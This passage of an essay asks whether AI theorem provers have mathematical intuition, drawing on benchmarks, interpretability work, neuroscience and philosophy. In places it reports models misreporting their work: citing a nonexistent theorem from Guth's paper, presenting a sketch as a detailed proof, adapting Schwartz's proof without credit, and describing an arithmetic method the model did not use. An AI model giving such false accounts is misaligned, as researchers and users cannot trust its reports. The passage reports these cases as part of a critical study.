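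This works well for zebras, but it is hard to say what contact with numbers would be. Nobody has seen the number 7, only seven plates or seven fingers, and nobody has seen a zero of the zeta function. If counting things is enough, computers have this contact too, since they can count files or the steps of their own programs. If contact means perceiving the number itself, it requires the kind of perception that Gödel claimed we have of sets, and we have no good evidence that people have it.

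Experience of space and movement is a more promising candidate. Venkatesh gives an example from analysis, where mathematicians treat functions as points and define a distance between them. Suppose *f* and *h* are at distance 2, and *g* is at distance 1 or less from each. With the usual distance, *g* must be exactly halfway between them. This is obvious to anyone who pictures three points, but proving it directly requires difficult work with integrals. A prover that has never moved through space might find such a step harder, but it can still prove the result by working through the integrals. The example is therefore evidence that bodily experience helps people find proofs, but not that "distance" is meaningless without it.

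### The checker and the prover

The objection that a machine manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean fits a proof checker much better than a prover. If someone replaces the word "prime" with "beer_glass" throughout a Lean file and the libraries it uses, the checker will accept exactly the same proofs. A prover trained on human writing may well do worse, because it has learned which ideas tend to be useful when the word "prime" appears. People would do worse too. Venkatesh notes that geometry written in terms of tables and chairs may be mathematically equivalent to geometry written in terms of points and lines, but nobody would understand it.

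This difference does not show that the prover knows what primes are, because a familiar word might only trigger a learned response. Better evidence would be internal states that change when the mathematics changes but not when only the wording does, and that affect which steps the prover tries.

One problem AlphaProof solved from the 2024 Olympiad was to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* is the same for every large enough *n*. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, for example, the greatest common divisor is 35 when *n* = 5 (the numbers are 35 and 245) but 1 when *n* = 6 (the numbers are 67 and 731).

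AlphaProof guessed that it should look at remainders after division by *ab* + 1, an expression that does not appear in the problem. One can see why this helps as follows:

1. The remainders of the powers of *a* and *b* repeat in cycles, so there is some *k* greater than 1 for which *a*ᵏ and *b*ᵏ both leave remainder 1.
2. Since *ab* is one less than *ab* + 1, multiplying *a* by −*b* also gives remainder 1. So *a*ᵏ⁻¹ must leave the same remainder as −*b*, which means that *ab* + 1 divides *a*ᵏ⁻¹ + *b*. In the same way, it divides *b*ᵏ⁻¹ + *a*.
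3. This happens again every *k* steps. If the greatest common divisor eventually stays the same, *ab* + 1 must divide both numbers for every large *n*, including multiples of *k*.
4. When *n* is a multiple of *k*, the two numbers have the same remainders as 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*. So *ab* + 1 divides both 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*, and it is too large to do so unless *a* and *b* are both 1.

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, then *ab* + 1 is 7 and *k* can be 6. Both 35 and 245 are divisible by 7, but 67 and 731 are not.

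Venkatesh solved the problem differently, by looking at remainders after division by one prime at a time. Number theorists do this by habit, partly because arithmetic with a prime divisor resembles the arithmetic they learned at school. This led him to the primes that divide *ab* + 1. AlphaProof used *ab* + 1 itself as the divisor, and so in effect dealt with all of those primes at once. Venkatesh does not know why it chose *ab* + 1, but suggests that it may have tried many divisors to see which simplified the problem.

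The expression is useful because of a fact about remainders, not because it resembles anything in the question. If the network's internal state reflected this fact, saying that the network worked by shape alone would be misleading, even though each multiplication inside it does. That description would be fairer if AlphaProof merely tried one divisor after another. The finished proof is the same in both cases. Searle might object that an internal state means something only to an observer who interprets it. But experiments inside networks can establish as fact whether a state changes with the remainders and whether the prover fails when someone alters that state.

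### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

Systems trained on text may also have learned the language of mathematics without its content. This possibility raises the question of how closely mathematical thinking and language are connected in people. In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) used functional MRI to scan 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists of equal academic standing. Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

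The participants listened to 72 statements from algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and 18 about subjects such as history. One mathematical statement was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." A third of the statements were true, a third false and a third grammatical but meaningless. After each one, they had four seconds to think before pressing a button to classify it. The mathematicians were right about 63% of the time on mathematics and 65% on the other statements. The humanities specialists scored 64% on the other statements but only 37% on mathematics, where guessing would give 33%.

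While the mathematicians thought about mathematics, regions at the sides, front and lower part of the brain became active in both hemispheres. The same regions responded to all four fields of mathematics, and more strongly to meaningful statements than to meaningless ones. Thinking about the non-mathematical statements activated different regions. The areas for mathematical judgement barely overlapped with those for processing sentences, and the very small overlap was not confirmed by the more precise analysis of individual participants. Language areas were active while people listened, but not while they reflected on the mathematics.

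Difficulty does not explain the result well, because even easy mathematical statements activated the mathematical regions more than hard non-mathematical ones did. Those regions also overlapped with regions that respond when people do simple sums or look at numbers. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics draws on brain circuits for number and space and makes little use of language circuits. They do not claim that these regions serve only mathematics, and they leave open whether language matters while children are learning. The study also does not show what causes the overlap. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that learning arithmetic might lay the foundation for higher mathematics, or becoming an expert might change how people do arithmetic.

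The study is good evidence that expert mathematical judgement in people is not just ordinary language processing. It doesn't show that a system trained on text cannot do mathematics or understand it, because we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained on. Mathematicians also learn most of their subject from books and lectures, yet their brains process it largely outside the language areas. A network might likewise come to handle mathematics differently from ordinary prose, and a scan of human brains can't show whether it does.

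The results also do not show that mathematicians think without manipulating symbols. Written formulas activated some of the same regions as advanced mathematics, and did so more strongly in mathematicians than in the other participants. The weaker response to meaningless statements suggests that these regions are sensitive to more than grammar, but it does not show how they detect meaning. The participants were also judging short statements within seconds, which is very different from finding a proof.

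The brain can develop this network, and support this kind of mathematical thinking, without eyesight. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, found a similar pattern of activity in blind mathematicians, who also used brain areas that normally process vision. But blind mathematicians learn about number and space through touch and movement, so their case does not show what a system could learn from text alone.

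## Telling intuition from memorised patterns

A system that learned from text has read a great many proofs, so when it produces one, some or all of the thinking may have been somebody else's. There are three main possibilities:

- retrieval: the system reproduces a stored proof, perhaps with small changes;
- stitching: it combines familiar templates, such as "to prove a claim about every *n*, try induction";
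- recognition: it responds to structure in the problem that carries over to new cases.

The sum 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 + … shows how intuition differs from memorised patterns. A prover that has only a stored proof about odd numbers can't use that proof here. A prover with the induction template can prove that the first *n* terms add up to *n*³, but only once somebody has suggested *n*³. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² because each odd number is the gap between one square and the next. A prover that has recognised this can check whether the new terms are gaps as well. They are the gaps between the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, so the first *n* terms add up to *n*³.

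Most people would call only the last of these intuition, though one proof may involve all three.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

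A machine could prove theorems by looking them up in a table that lists a proof for every provable statement of up to 300 characters. A proof checker would accept everything it printed, so valid proofs cannot, in principle, rule out retrieval.

In practice, nobody could build the lookup table. Even if grammar and good sense left only two options for each character, there would be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 300-character statements. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A prover that did well on a random sample of these statements would have to do more than look them up.

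But testers use a few hundred statements that aren't chosen at random and often come from textbooks and competitions whose solutions are online. A lookup table covering those could be quite small. The argument from size also doesn't rule out a prover that stitches memorised templates together, since a thousand templates used in chains of ten give 10³⁰ combinations. To find out what a real prover is doing, testers have to change the questions, use questions with unpublished answers, or look inside the network.

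### Changing the question

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to tiny movements people made when the count reached the right number. The horse failed when nobody in sight knew the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) cites the horse as a cautionary tale. In the article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggests that researchers study AI with methods adapted from research on babies and animals.

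In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school word problems from a popular test into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template in 50 ways, and tested 25 language models on the results. Scores generally fell, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered scores by up to 65%. For example, a question about counting apples might mention that five of them are small, and a model that often sees "five of them" before a subtraction may subtract five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

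The variation in scores is weaker evidence of fragility than Mirzadeh and colleagues took it to be. One model's best and worst scores across the 50 sets of questions differed by more than 12 points, but a model with a steady 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points by luck alone. The lower averages are better evidence that some models had seen the original questions, though GPT-4o's average hardly changed. The errors caused by irrelevant clauses suggest stitching more than retrieval, because the clauses seem to trigger a template that doesn't fit.

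In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues tested for this more directly with 279 hard competition problems. They made two versions of each problem, one that the original method still solved and one that looked similar but needed a different method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower when the original method no longer worked. Some of its mistakes came from using that method anyway, but the problems that needed a different method were also harder.

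These tests looked at final answers. For formal proofs, *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that rewriting Lean statements without changing their meaning lowered provers' success rates. With one attempt per problem, the rate fell from 58.0% to 53.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open model, and from 58.9% to 56.0% for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. With eight attempts, Goedel's rate fell only from 77.5% to 76.7%. A prover that looked up proofs by their exact wording would have dropped almost to zero. These provers are much closer to one that responds only to structure, whose success rate would not have dropped at all.

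In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts disguise 30 advanced problems more thoroughly. One original problem was to prove that the weighted averages of the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) make up a certain triangle. The disguised version was to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points, where a convex set is one that includes the whole line segment between any two of its members. Most of the models solved the originals substantially more often than the disguised versions.

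However, some of the drop may come from work the disguise adds, because the prover now has to know or prove that the smallest convex set consists of the weighted averages. The numbers are also small. GPT-5.4 proved about 11% of the whole benchmark, and at that rate it would solve only about three of 30 undisguised problems.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

The First Proof challenge uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released the first ten in February, each with a solution of roughly five pages or less. They also tested the problems on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think.

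The solutions were private, but some related material was still available to the models. Martin Hairer had posted a short proof sketch on a personal homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as though it were a detailed proof. On Lauren Williams's question, the models often switched to a similar problem that somebody had already solved. Tammy Kolda received an answer better than Kolda's own, with an insight Kolda had missed. A search then found the answer's main idea in an existing paper.

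For the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves, gave the systems no human help, and had thirty experts grade the answers. They first tried the candidate problems on several models and discarded two that turned out to be too close to published results. Seven of the remaining ten problems were solved by at least one system.

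One of the seven problems came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it for about four. The new problem replaced the paper strip with triangles that shrink along one side and stretch along the other two, so the published theorem no longer applied. Schwartz wrote in advance that an AI would have to either find its own proof or realise that his published article was relevant and translate its arguments.

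Three systems worked out how to adapt each step of the paper's arguments to surfaces that stretch. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do this fairly quickly. The three followed the paper closely without giving it proper credit, and two even reused its labels B, T, D and H. The fourth system applied Schwartz's theorem directly, as a machine limited to retrieval would, and failed because the theorem does not allow the triangles to stretch. One successful system, ProofCouncil, also built a surface from six triangles that surprised the referees.

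Two other problems are stronger evidence against retrieval. Sucharit Sarkar's problem used a definition that Sarkar believed was completely new, and all four systems found a counterexample. But the solution was an example, as with the famous problems Gowers discussed, and language models are good at finding examples. The other problem concerned a heat equation with random noise. ProofCouncil's proof took a different route from the human one and established a stronger result along the way, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless. It combined two familiar parts in a new way: a recent technique for controlling irregular terms and a classical argument about long-run behaviour.

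The failures suggest that the systems sometimes relied on something like retrieval even when there was no result to retrieve. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to solve it by citing a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. In a problem about weighted coin tosses, the main human insight was a connection to a conjecture about sums of real numbers. None of the systems used this connection, although one earned a passing grade with a new partial result.

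First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three systems solved four, three and none, and that ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could search the web. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against combining these results with the previous round's because the problems and the scoring had changed.

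The systems have now succeeded too often for retrieval of finished proofs to be a plausible general explanation. It is harder to tell whether they are combining memorised patterns or using something like intuitive recognition, partly because their answers often omit sources. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

### Lost papers and a new opening

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had not known about these papers and called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is clearly retrieval.

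Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. The question is whether the sum of 1/(*a* ln *a*) over all members *a* of such a set can be much more than 1 if every member is very large. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to prove that it cannot.

Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that ChatGPT's strategy surprised specialists. People who had tried the problem had begun by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form, but according to Terence Tao, its proof implicitly linked numbers to probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

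If specialists all begin with the same translation, a system that merely copied their habits would probably begin with it too. So this proof is evidence against simple imitation. But one success, which became famous because it was surprising, can't show how often the model produces such proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how much of a solution was already in the literature. Price's earlier solutions to Erdős problems mostly reused known techniques.

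Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance so that failures would be counted as well as successes. Five AI models tried to settle each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, or about two, and the others settled none.

This does not mean that GPT-6 Astra solves problems only by remembering the answers. In First Proof it solved seven out of ten problems whose answers were not public either. The First Proof problems had human solutions of at most twelve pages, while Bloom had chosen the Erdős problems partly for their difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that a fixed list doesn't remove the problem of contamination. A model may reproduce a known solution or combine known techniques in a way that would count as real research, and it can be hard to tell where a particular proof falls between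 the two.

### What researchers found inside networks

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After thousands more rounds of training on the same sums, it got the others right too.

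By then the network had found a method. It treated each number as an angle, so that adding numbers meant adding angles, and it combined the angles using the identity

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

The network then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The right answer scores 1. With a single clock hand that takes 113 steps per turn, the answer next to it scores 0.998, too close to separate reliably. The network therefore used five hands that moved at different speeds. A hand that moves 14 times as fast gives the neighbouring answer a score of only about 0.71.

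Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by interfering with the network. It failed when they removed the five speeds, and did slightly better when they removed everything that varied at other speeds. This is a small, real case of Block's point, because the network gave the same correct answers to the training sums before and after it found the method. Researchers could tell the difference only by testing it on new sums or looking inside it.

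Larger models seem to use less tidy methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do ordinary arithmetic and in 2024 described the method as a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one part of a model might make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, another might do the same for answers ending in 8, and a few more such rules would single out 158. Each rule is narrow and no part of the model carries out the whole subtraction, so this looks like stitching on a very small scale.

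Later work makes the contrast less sharp. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models also represented numbers partly as angles and used them to add. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit of 6 + 9. The second pathway was also active when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume from the volume number, without any explicit sum. A memorised fact about digits had become part of a method that worked in new situations. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the 1.

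These studies cover only arithmetic, and a research-level proof needs far more, so they can't show how ChatGPT found the proof about primitive sets. They do show that training can replace stored answers with a general method, and that a model's own explanation is poor evidence of which of the two it used.

### Starting without any mathematics

In Peter Sarnak's test, a prover has to settle Ramanujan's conjecture without outside data or theory, so it could not rely on memorised mathematics. Gamburd reports that Sarnak calls it the AlphaZero Test because AlphaZero also started without human examples.

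The conjecture, from 1916, concerns the numbers one gets by multiplying out

*x*(1 − *x*)²⁴(1 − *x*²)²⁴(1 − *x*³)²⁴ …

The result begins *x* − 24*x*² + 252*x*³ − 1472*x*⁴ + 4830*x*⁵. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime *p*, the number in front of *x*ᵖ lies between −2*p*^(11/2) and 2*p*^(11/2). For *p* = 5 the upper limit is about 13,975, well above 4830. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974, using a large body of geometry that mathematicians had developed over the preceding decades for a related purpose.

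Sarnak expects provers to fail in the same way on most theorems whose known proofs depend on developing a theory. He thinks provers can produce only derivatives of human theories, much as the chess program Stockfish built on human chess knowledge. Gamburd considers OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof such a derivative, because the agents could draw on everything in the open literature.

No human mathematician would pass this test either. Ramanujan had unusually good intuition and little formal training, but he found the conjecture without proving it, and Deligne, who proved it, had read a great deal of other people's mathematics. We would therefore learn little from a failure, but a pass would be very strong evidence against both retrieval and stitching, since the prover would have had nothing to retrieve or stitch together.

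A fairer test would give a prover only the mathematics that was available before Deligne's proof. Failure would then be more informative, because Deligne succeeded from the same starting point. It would be hard to keep later ideas out of the training data while leaving the prover enough text to learn from.

### Whether people do anything else

Simon thought expert intuition was recognition based on stored patterns, and mathematicians sometimes describe their work similarly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of Sauer's tricks is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer was stunned to find this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems, and called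 the solutions "deeply creative".

If reusing a known trick is not intuition, then neither is much of Sauer's work, nor the graduate student's adaptation of Schwartz's proof. The skill is in seeing that a trick fits a problem where nobody has used it. That is hard to distinguish from recognising structure, so stitching known tricks together and recognising structure are probably two ends of a scale. A template such as "try induction" is tied to the form of a statement, while a more abstract pattern, such as "look for a sequence whose successive differences are the terms", applies to sums that look nothing alike.

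Some differences between people and machines would remain even if both relied on stored patterns. People seem to need far fewer examples. A mathematician may begin research after studying a few thousand proofs, whereas AlphaProof practised on some 80 million formal statements. People may also be better at noticing that a pattern isn't working. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system of that name often kept trying to repair the same problem in a proof without making progress, though this is based on a model's reading of the logs. Mathematicians get stuck too, but few would credit a colleague with a theorem that doesn't exist, as models sometimes do.

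These differences are in how quickly patterns form and how well the prover judges whether one fits, and future systems may well reduce them. Whether people also have some further ability is an open question. Daniel Litt told Castelvecchi that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math".

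## Whether intuition has to be felt

Mathematicians sometimes say that a claim looks true, or that everything suddenly fell into place. Many philosophers think an intuition is this kind of presentational experience, a conscious state in which a truth seems to be shown to the thinker. On this view, a machine could recognise patterns better than any expert and still have no intuitions, if nothing ever seemed true to it.

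### Having the impression that something is true

Bengson (2015), in *The Intellectual Given*, uses the example √2209 = 47 to distinguish intuition from belief. Someone who has memorised this equation believes it, but it doesn't strike them as true when they think about it, whereas it does strike them as true that three is more than two. Bengson calls the second kind of state a presentation, and counts ordinary seeing as another example.

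A presentation is not a belief, because the impression that something is true can persist in someone who knows it is false. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines with differently angled arrowheads look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, people who know Russell's paradox may still have the impression that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, although the paradox shows that this axiom is false.

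Bengson also distinguishes intuition from an inclination to believe. He imagines a scientist who has read decisive evidence against his own theory. The theory no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to it because he wants it to be right. Hunches aren't intuitions either, because someone can have a hunch without any impression of being shown that it is correct. By this standard, a mathematician's hunch that induction is worth trying is not an intuition.

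People can also learn a theorem without having an intuition of it. Bengson's example is that there are infinitely many primes, which he knows from Euclid's proof. Euclid multiplies any finite list of primes and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so none of its prime factors are on the list. Descartes would say that each step still needs an intuition, even though the theorem doesn't.

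In *What Intuitions Are Like* (2011), Chudnoff thinks that when someone has an intuition, a claim seems true to them and they also seem to be aware of what makes it true. Similarly, someone looking at a red car seems to see the redness itself, whereas a driver who reads 60 on the speedometer seems to see that the car is doing 60 but sees only a sign of the speed. Chudnoff's mathematical example is the claim that every diameter of a circle is a line of symmetry. A person imagines folding a circle along a diameter and pictures the halves coinciding. The claim then seems true because of what circles and diameters are, and the person seems to be aware of this.

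*The nature of intuitive justification* (Chudnoff, 2010) gives an example that can be understood without a picture. Adding the sum of two numbers to their difference and halving the result gives the larger number. For 3 and 8, that is (11 + 5)/2 = 8. This works because the sum is the larger number plus the smaller one, and adding the difference turns the smaller one into a second copy of the larger.

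One could object that a person who thinks this through has inferred the claim from premises rather than intuited it. Chudnoff answers that following an argument feels different from having the subject matter before one's mind. Perhaps it does, but the same thoughts make up a short proof, and Lean would accept a formal version of that proof from a prover that felt nothing. The philosopher Manning finds it plausible that in perception we sometimes seem to be aware of what makes a claim true, but calls extending this to abstract things "plenty controversial".

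*The Problem of Intuitive Presence* (Egler, 2022) raises a difficulty for all such views. For example, when people consider the claim that two different circles share at most two points, most picture one pair of overlapping circles, and the claim then seems to them to hold for every pair. Egler asks how one imagined case can seem to reveal a fact about all cases.

A proof answers a different question, namely why the claim does hold for every pair. Put the centre of one circle at (0, 0) and the centre of the other at (*d*, 0), and call the radii *r* and *s*. A shared point satisfies

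*x*² + *y*² = *r*² and (*x* − *d*)² + *y*² = *s*².

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*dx* − *d*² = *r*² − *s*². If *d* is not 0, this allows only one value of *x*, and then at most two values of *y*. If *d* is 0, the circles have the same centre and different radii, so they never meet. Picturing the circles may make someone sure of the general claim, but the equations cover the cases nobody pictured.

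*The phenomenology of intuition* (Koksvik, 2017) describes what it is like to have an intuition. The experience has a valence, meaning that the claim seems either true or false. For example, the claim that 0.999… equals 1 seems false to many people, although it is true. An intuition also seems to concern an objective fact, unlike a preference for cold autumn days. And it pushes the person toward a belief, so that withholding the belief takes felt effort. This push can be weak or strong, which Koksvik thinks Bengson's account cannot fully explain. Bengson allows intuitions to be more or less vivid, but a claim can seem true quite clearly and still only weakly.

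### Ordinary judgement under another name

The philosopher Timothy Williamson doubts that intuition is a special state. He thinks that what philosophers call intuitions are ordinary judgements, or inclinations to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) quotes his report that he is "aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe". He is inclined to believe the false axiom about sets, but resists because he knows better. He grants that mathematical intuition can have a rich, almost perceptual feel, for instance in geometry, but not that every intuition does.

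Chudnoff replies that some people say the axiom still seems true to them although they feel no inclination to believe it. An unconscious inclination can't be the intuition, which is conscious, and they ought to notice a conscious one. Chudnoff suggests that Williamson finds no further experience because he is looking for the wrong thing. An intuition consists of thoughts and imaginings organised in a certain way, as a statue consists of clay, so nobody should expect to find it as a separate experience alongside them.

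This is a possible explanation, but it makes the view hard to test, because finding the experience counts as confirmation and anyone who doesn't find it must have looked in the wrong way. Careful observers disagree about what is in their own minds, and there is no accepted method for settling such disagreements. Still, the dispute has changed some minds. Paul Boghossian once wrote that "intuition" seemed to name the mystery instead of solving it. Boghossian (2020) reports that he has substantially changed his mind and now thinks nobody can explain knowledge that is independent of experience without appealing to intuitions.

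### What this means for a prover

Suppose Bengson and Chudnoff are right, and suppose that today's provers are not conscious, which nobody has established. Then a prover has no intuitions. It still produces valid proofs, so producing them does not require intuitions in this sense. We can't infer anything about the quality of the proofs from this, because whether a proof obeys the rules does not depend on what it was like to write it.

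Some people with damage to the visual areas of the brain say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but guess correctly what is there. Bengson imagines a case of "intuitive blindsight", in which someone reliably gives right answers to abstract questions although the answers don't strike them as true. Other people could trust such a person only because of their record. With an unconscious prover, they can check the proof.

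If we define intuition by what it does, it doesn't have to be conscious. Bengson mentions that presentations could be defined by their causes and effects, though he defines intuitions as conscious. Williamson also speaks of conscious inclinations, so his view alone doesn't imply that machines have intuitions. To get that result, we would have to add that an inclination is whatever makes a judgement more likely.

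AlphaProof's network then has something close to an intuition. It ranks proof steps without reasoning from stated grounds, and its ratings come in degrees. They can persist against the evidence, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. In the invented search for a proof about odd numbers, the network still rated simplifying the formula highest after the search had turned to induction. The resemblance is partial because the probability the network assigns to a step concerns what to try, not what is true. Its estimate of how much work is left in a proof is closer to a judgement about truth.

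Neither definition settles whether a prover knows its theorem. Someone who thinks intuition must be felt could argue that a machine without feeling knows no mathematics, but they would have to show that mathematical knowledge always depends on felt intuition. Chudnoff argues only that having an intuition gives a person some justification, which leaves room for other sources. Most people who know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true were told so. One could reply that their knowledge depends on experts who saw that each step was right. But nobody has seen this for every step of the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map, because part of it is a computer calculation too long for anyone to survey. So either nobody learned from that proof that four colours are enough, or people can learn a theorem without anyone intuiting every step.

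Someone who defines intuition by its function would also have to argue that a prover has beliefs, and that a reliable process is enough to turn a true belief into knowledge. The second claim is controversial. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against his power, who comes to believe that the president is in New York. Many philosophers deny that Norman knows this, even though he is right. A prover's untested hunch may be in the same position as Norman's belief, but a finished proof supplies grounds that others can inspect.

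### What an "aha" is worth

The experience of intuition might make people better at mathematics, even if a prover doesn't need it. Psychologists have tested, mostly with short puzzles, how well the feeling of sudden insight predicts a correct answer.

Carola Salvi and colleagues published four such experiments in 2016. In one, people saw three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and looked for a word that goes with all three (here "apple"). They had about 15 seconds, and then reported whether the answer had come to them suddenly or through step-by-step work. The sudden answers were correct 94% of the time, compared with 78% for the others. In a visual task, the figures were 78% and 68%.

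Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives only when unconscious work is complete, whereas someone working step by step can offer a half-finished answer as time runs out. If so, part of the gap in accuracy comes from the deadline, and a mathematician with months to spare might not show it. People may also be more willing to call an answer sudden when they feel sure of it. An accuracy of 94% is good for word puzzles but too low for proofs. If each of twenty steps independently had a 94% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right only 29% of the time.

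The feeling also seems to come too late to guide the search. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose steadily for algebra problems, but for puzzles that needed an insight they stayed low until just before the answer. People also could not predict which of these puzzles they would solve. This fits Poincaré's story of the omnibus, where the certainty arrived together with the idea and so could not have led him to it.

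In 2020 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues showed that an "aha" about one thing can make people more confident of another. They gave 300 people statements in which one word was scrambled, such as a claim that "ithlium" is the lightest metal. Solving the anagram gave no evidence that the statement was true, but people who solved it rated the statement as truer, even when it was false. The effect was especially strong, at about 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha".

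A 2022 follow-up used claims that are harder to look up, such as the idea that people's core qualities are fixed. Among 3,000 participants, solving an anagram with an "aha" again made the claims seem truer. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, the effect appeared only when the claim and the "aha" occurred together.

The two sets of results are compatible. An "aha" is decent evidence that a person has solved something, but poor evidence of what they have solved. A mathematician who suddenly sees how to prove one step may feel certain of the whole theorem even though the difficulty lies in another step. The experiments did not test mathematicians on proofs, so how often this happens is unknown.

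### Ramanujan's certainty

Srinivasa Ramanujan was almost the opposite of a prover without consciousness. He filled notebooks with more than 3,000 results, mostly without proofs, and said the goddess Namagiri showed him formulas in dreams. Bruce Berndt, who spent about two decades editing the notebooks and proving their results, found few serious mistakes.

Bengson uses a famous story about Ramanujan as an example of intuition. Ramanujan notices that a cab's number is 1729 and immediately sees that this is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two ways: 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³. But Ramanujan had written both sums in a notebook years earlier. He may simply have remembered them, in which case the story is closer to the example of √2209 = 47 than to what Bengson calls a presentation.

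Ramanujan left few written proofs partly because paper was expensive. He worked on a slate and copied down mainly the results. He probably had derivations for many of them, though not always rigorous ones. His Cambridge colleague J. E. Littlewood thought Ramanujan had no clear idea of what a proof was. If the evidence and his intuition together made him certain, he looked no further.

This led Ramanujan badly astray with prime numbers. In his first letter to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, in 1913, he claimed to have a function that gives the number of primes up to *x* almost exactly, with an error that stays small however large *x* becomes. Riemann had already found what is in effect the same function, and it is very accurate. It gives about 168.4 for the number of primes up to 1,000, and the correct number is 168. But it is off by 29 at a million and by 1,828 at ten billion, and a theorem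 that Littlewood proved in 1914 implies that the error eventually exceeds any limit.

Hardy explained the mistake by saying that Ramanujan's theory was what one might expect if the zeta function had no complex zeros. Those zeros, which Ramanujan had left out, produce the waves in the prime count. He would have learned about them from the theory of complex functions, which he did not know. Bengson's *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry* includes familiarity with the relevant facts among the conditions under which intuition tends to succeed. Ramanujan did not meet that condition here, but he seems to have been as certain as usual.

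Another error in the letter was useful. Ramanujan claimed that a formula, rounded to the nearest whole number, always gives the coefficients of a particular infinite series. The formula works for the first few coefficients but later fails. Hardy called the claim one of the most fruitful Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of positive whole numbers. An intuition can therefore be an excellent guide to what is worth studying even when it is wrong.

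### When a model says that something feels right

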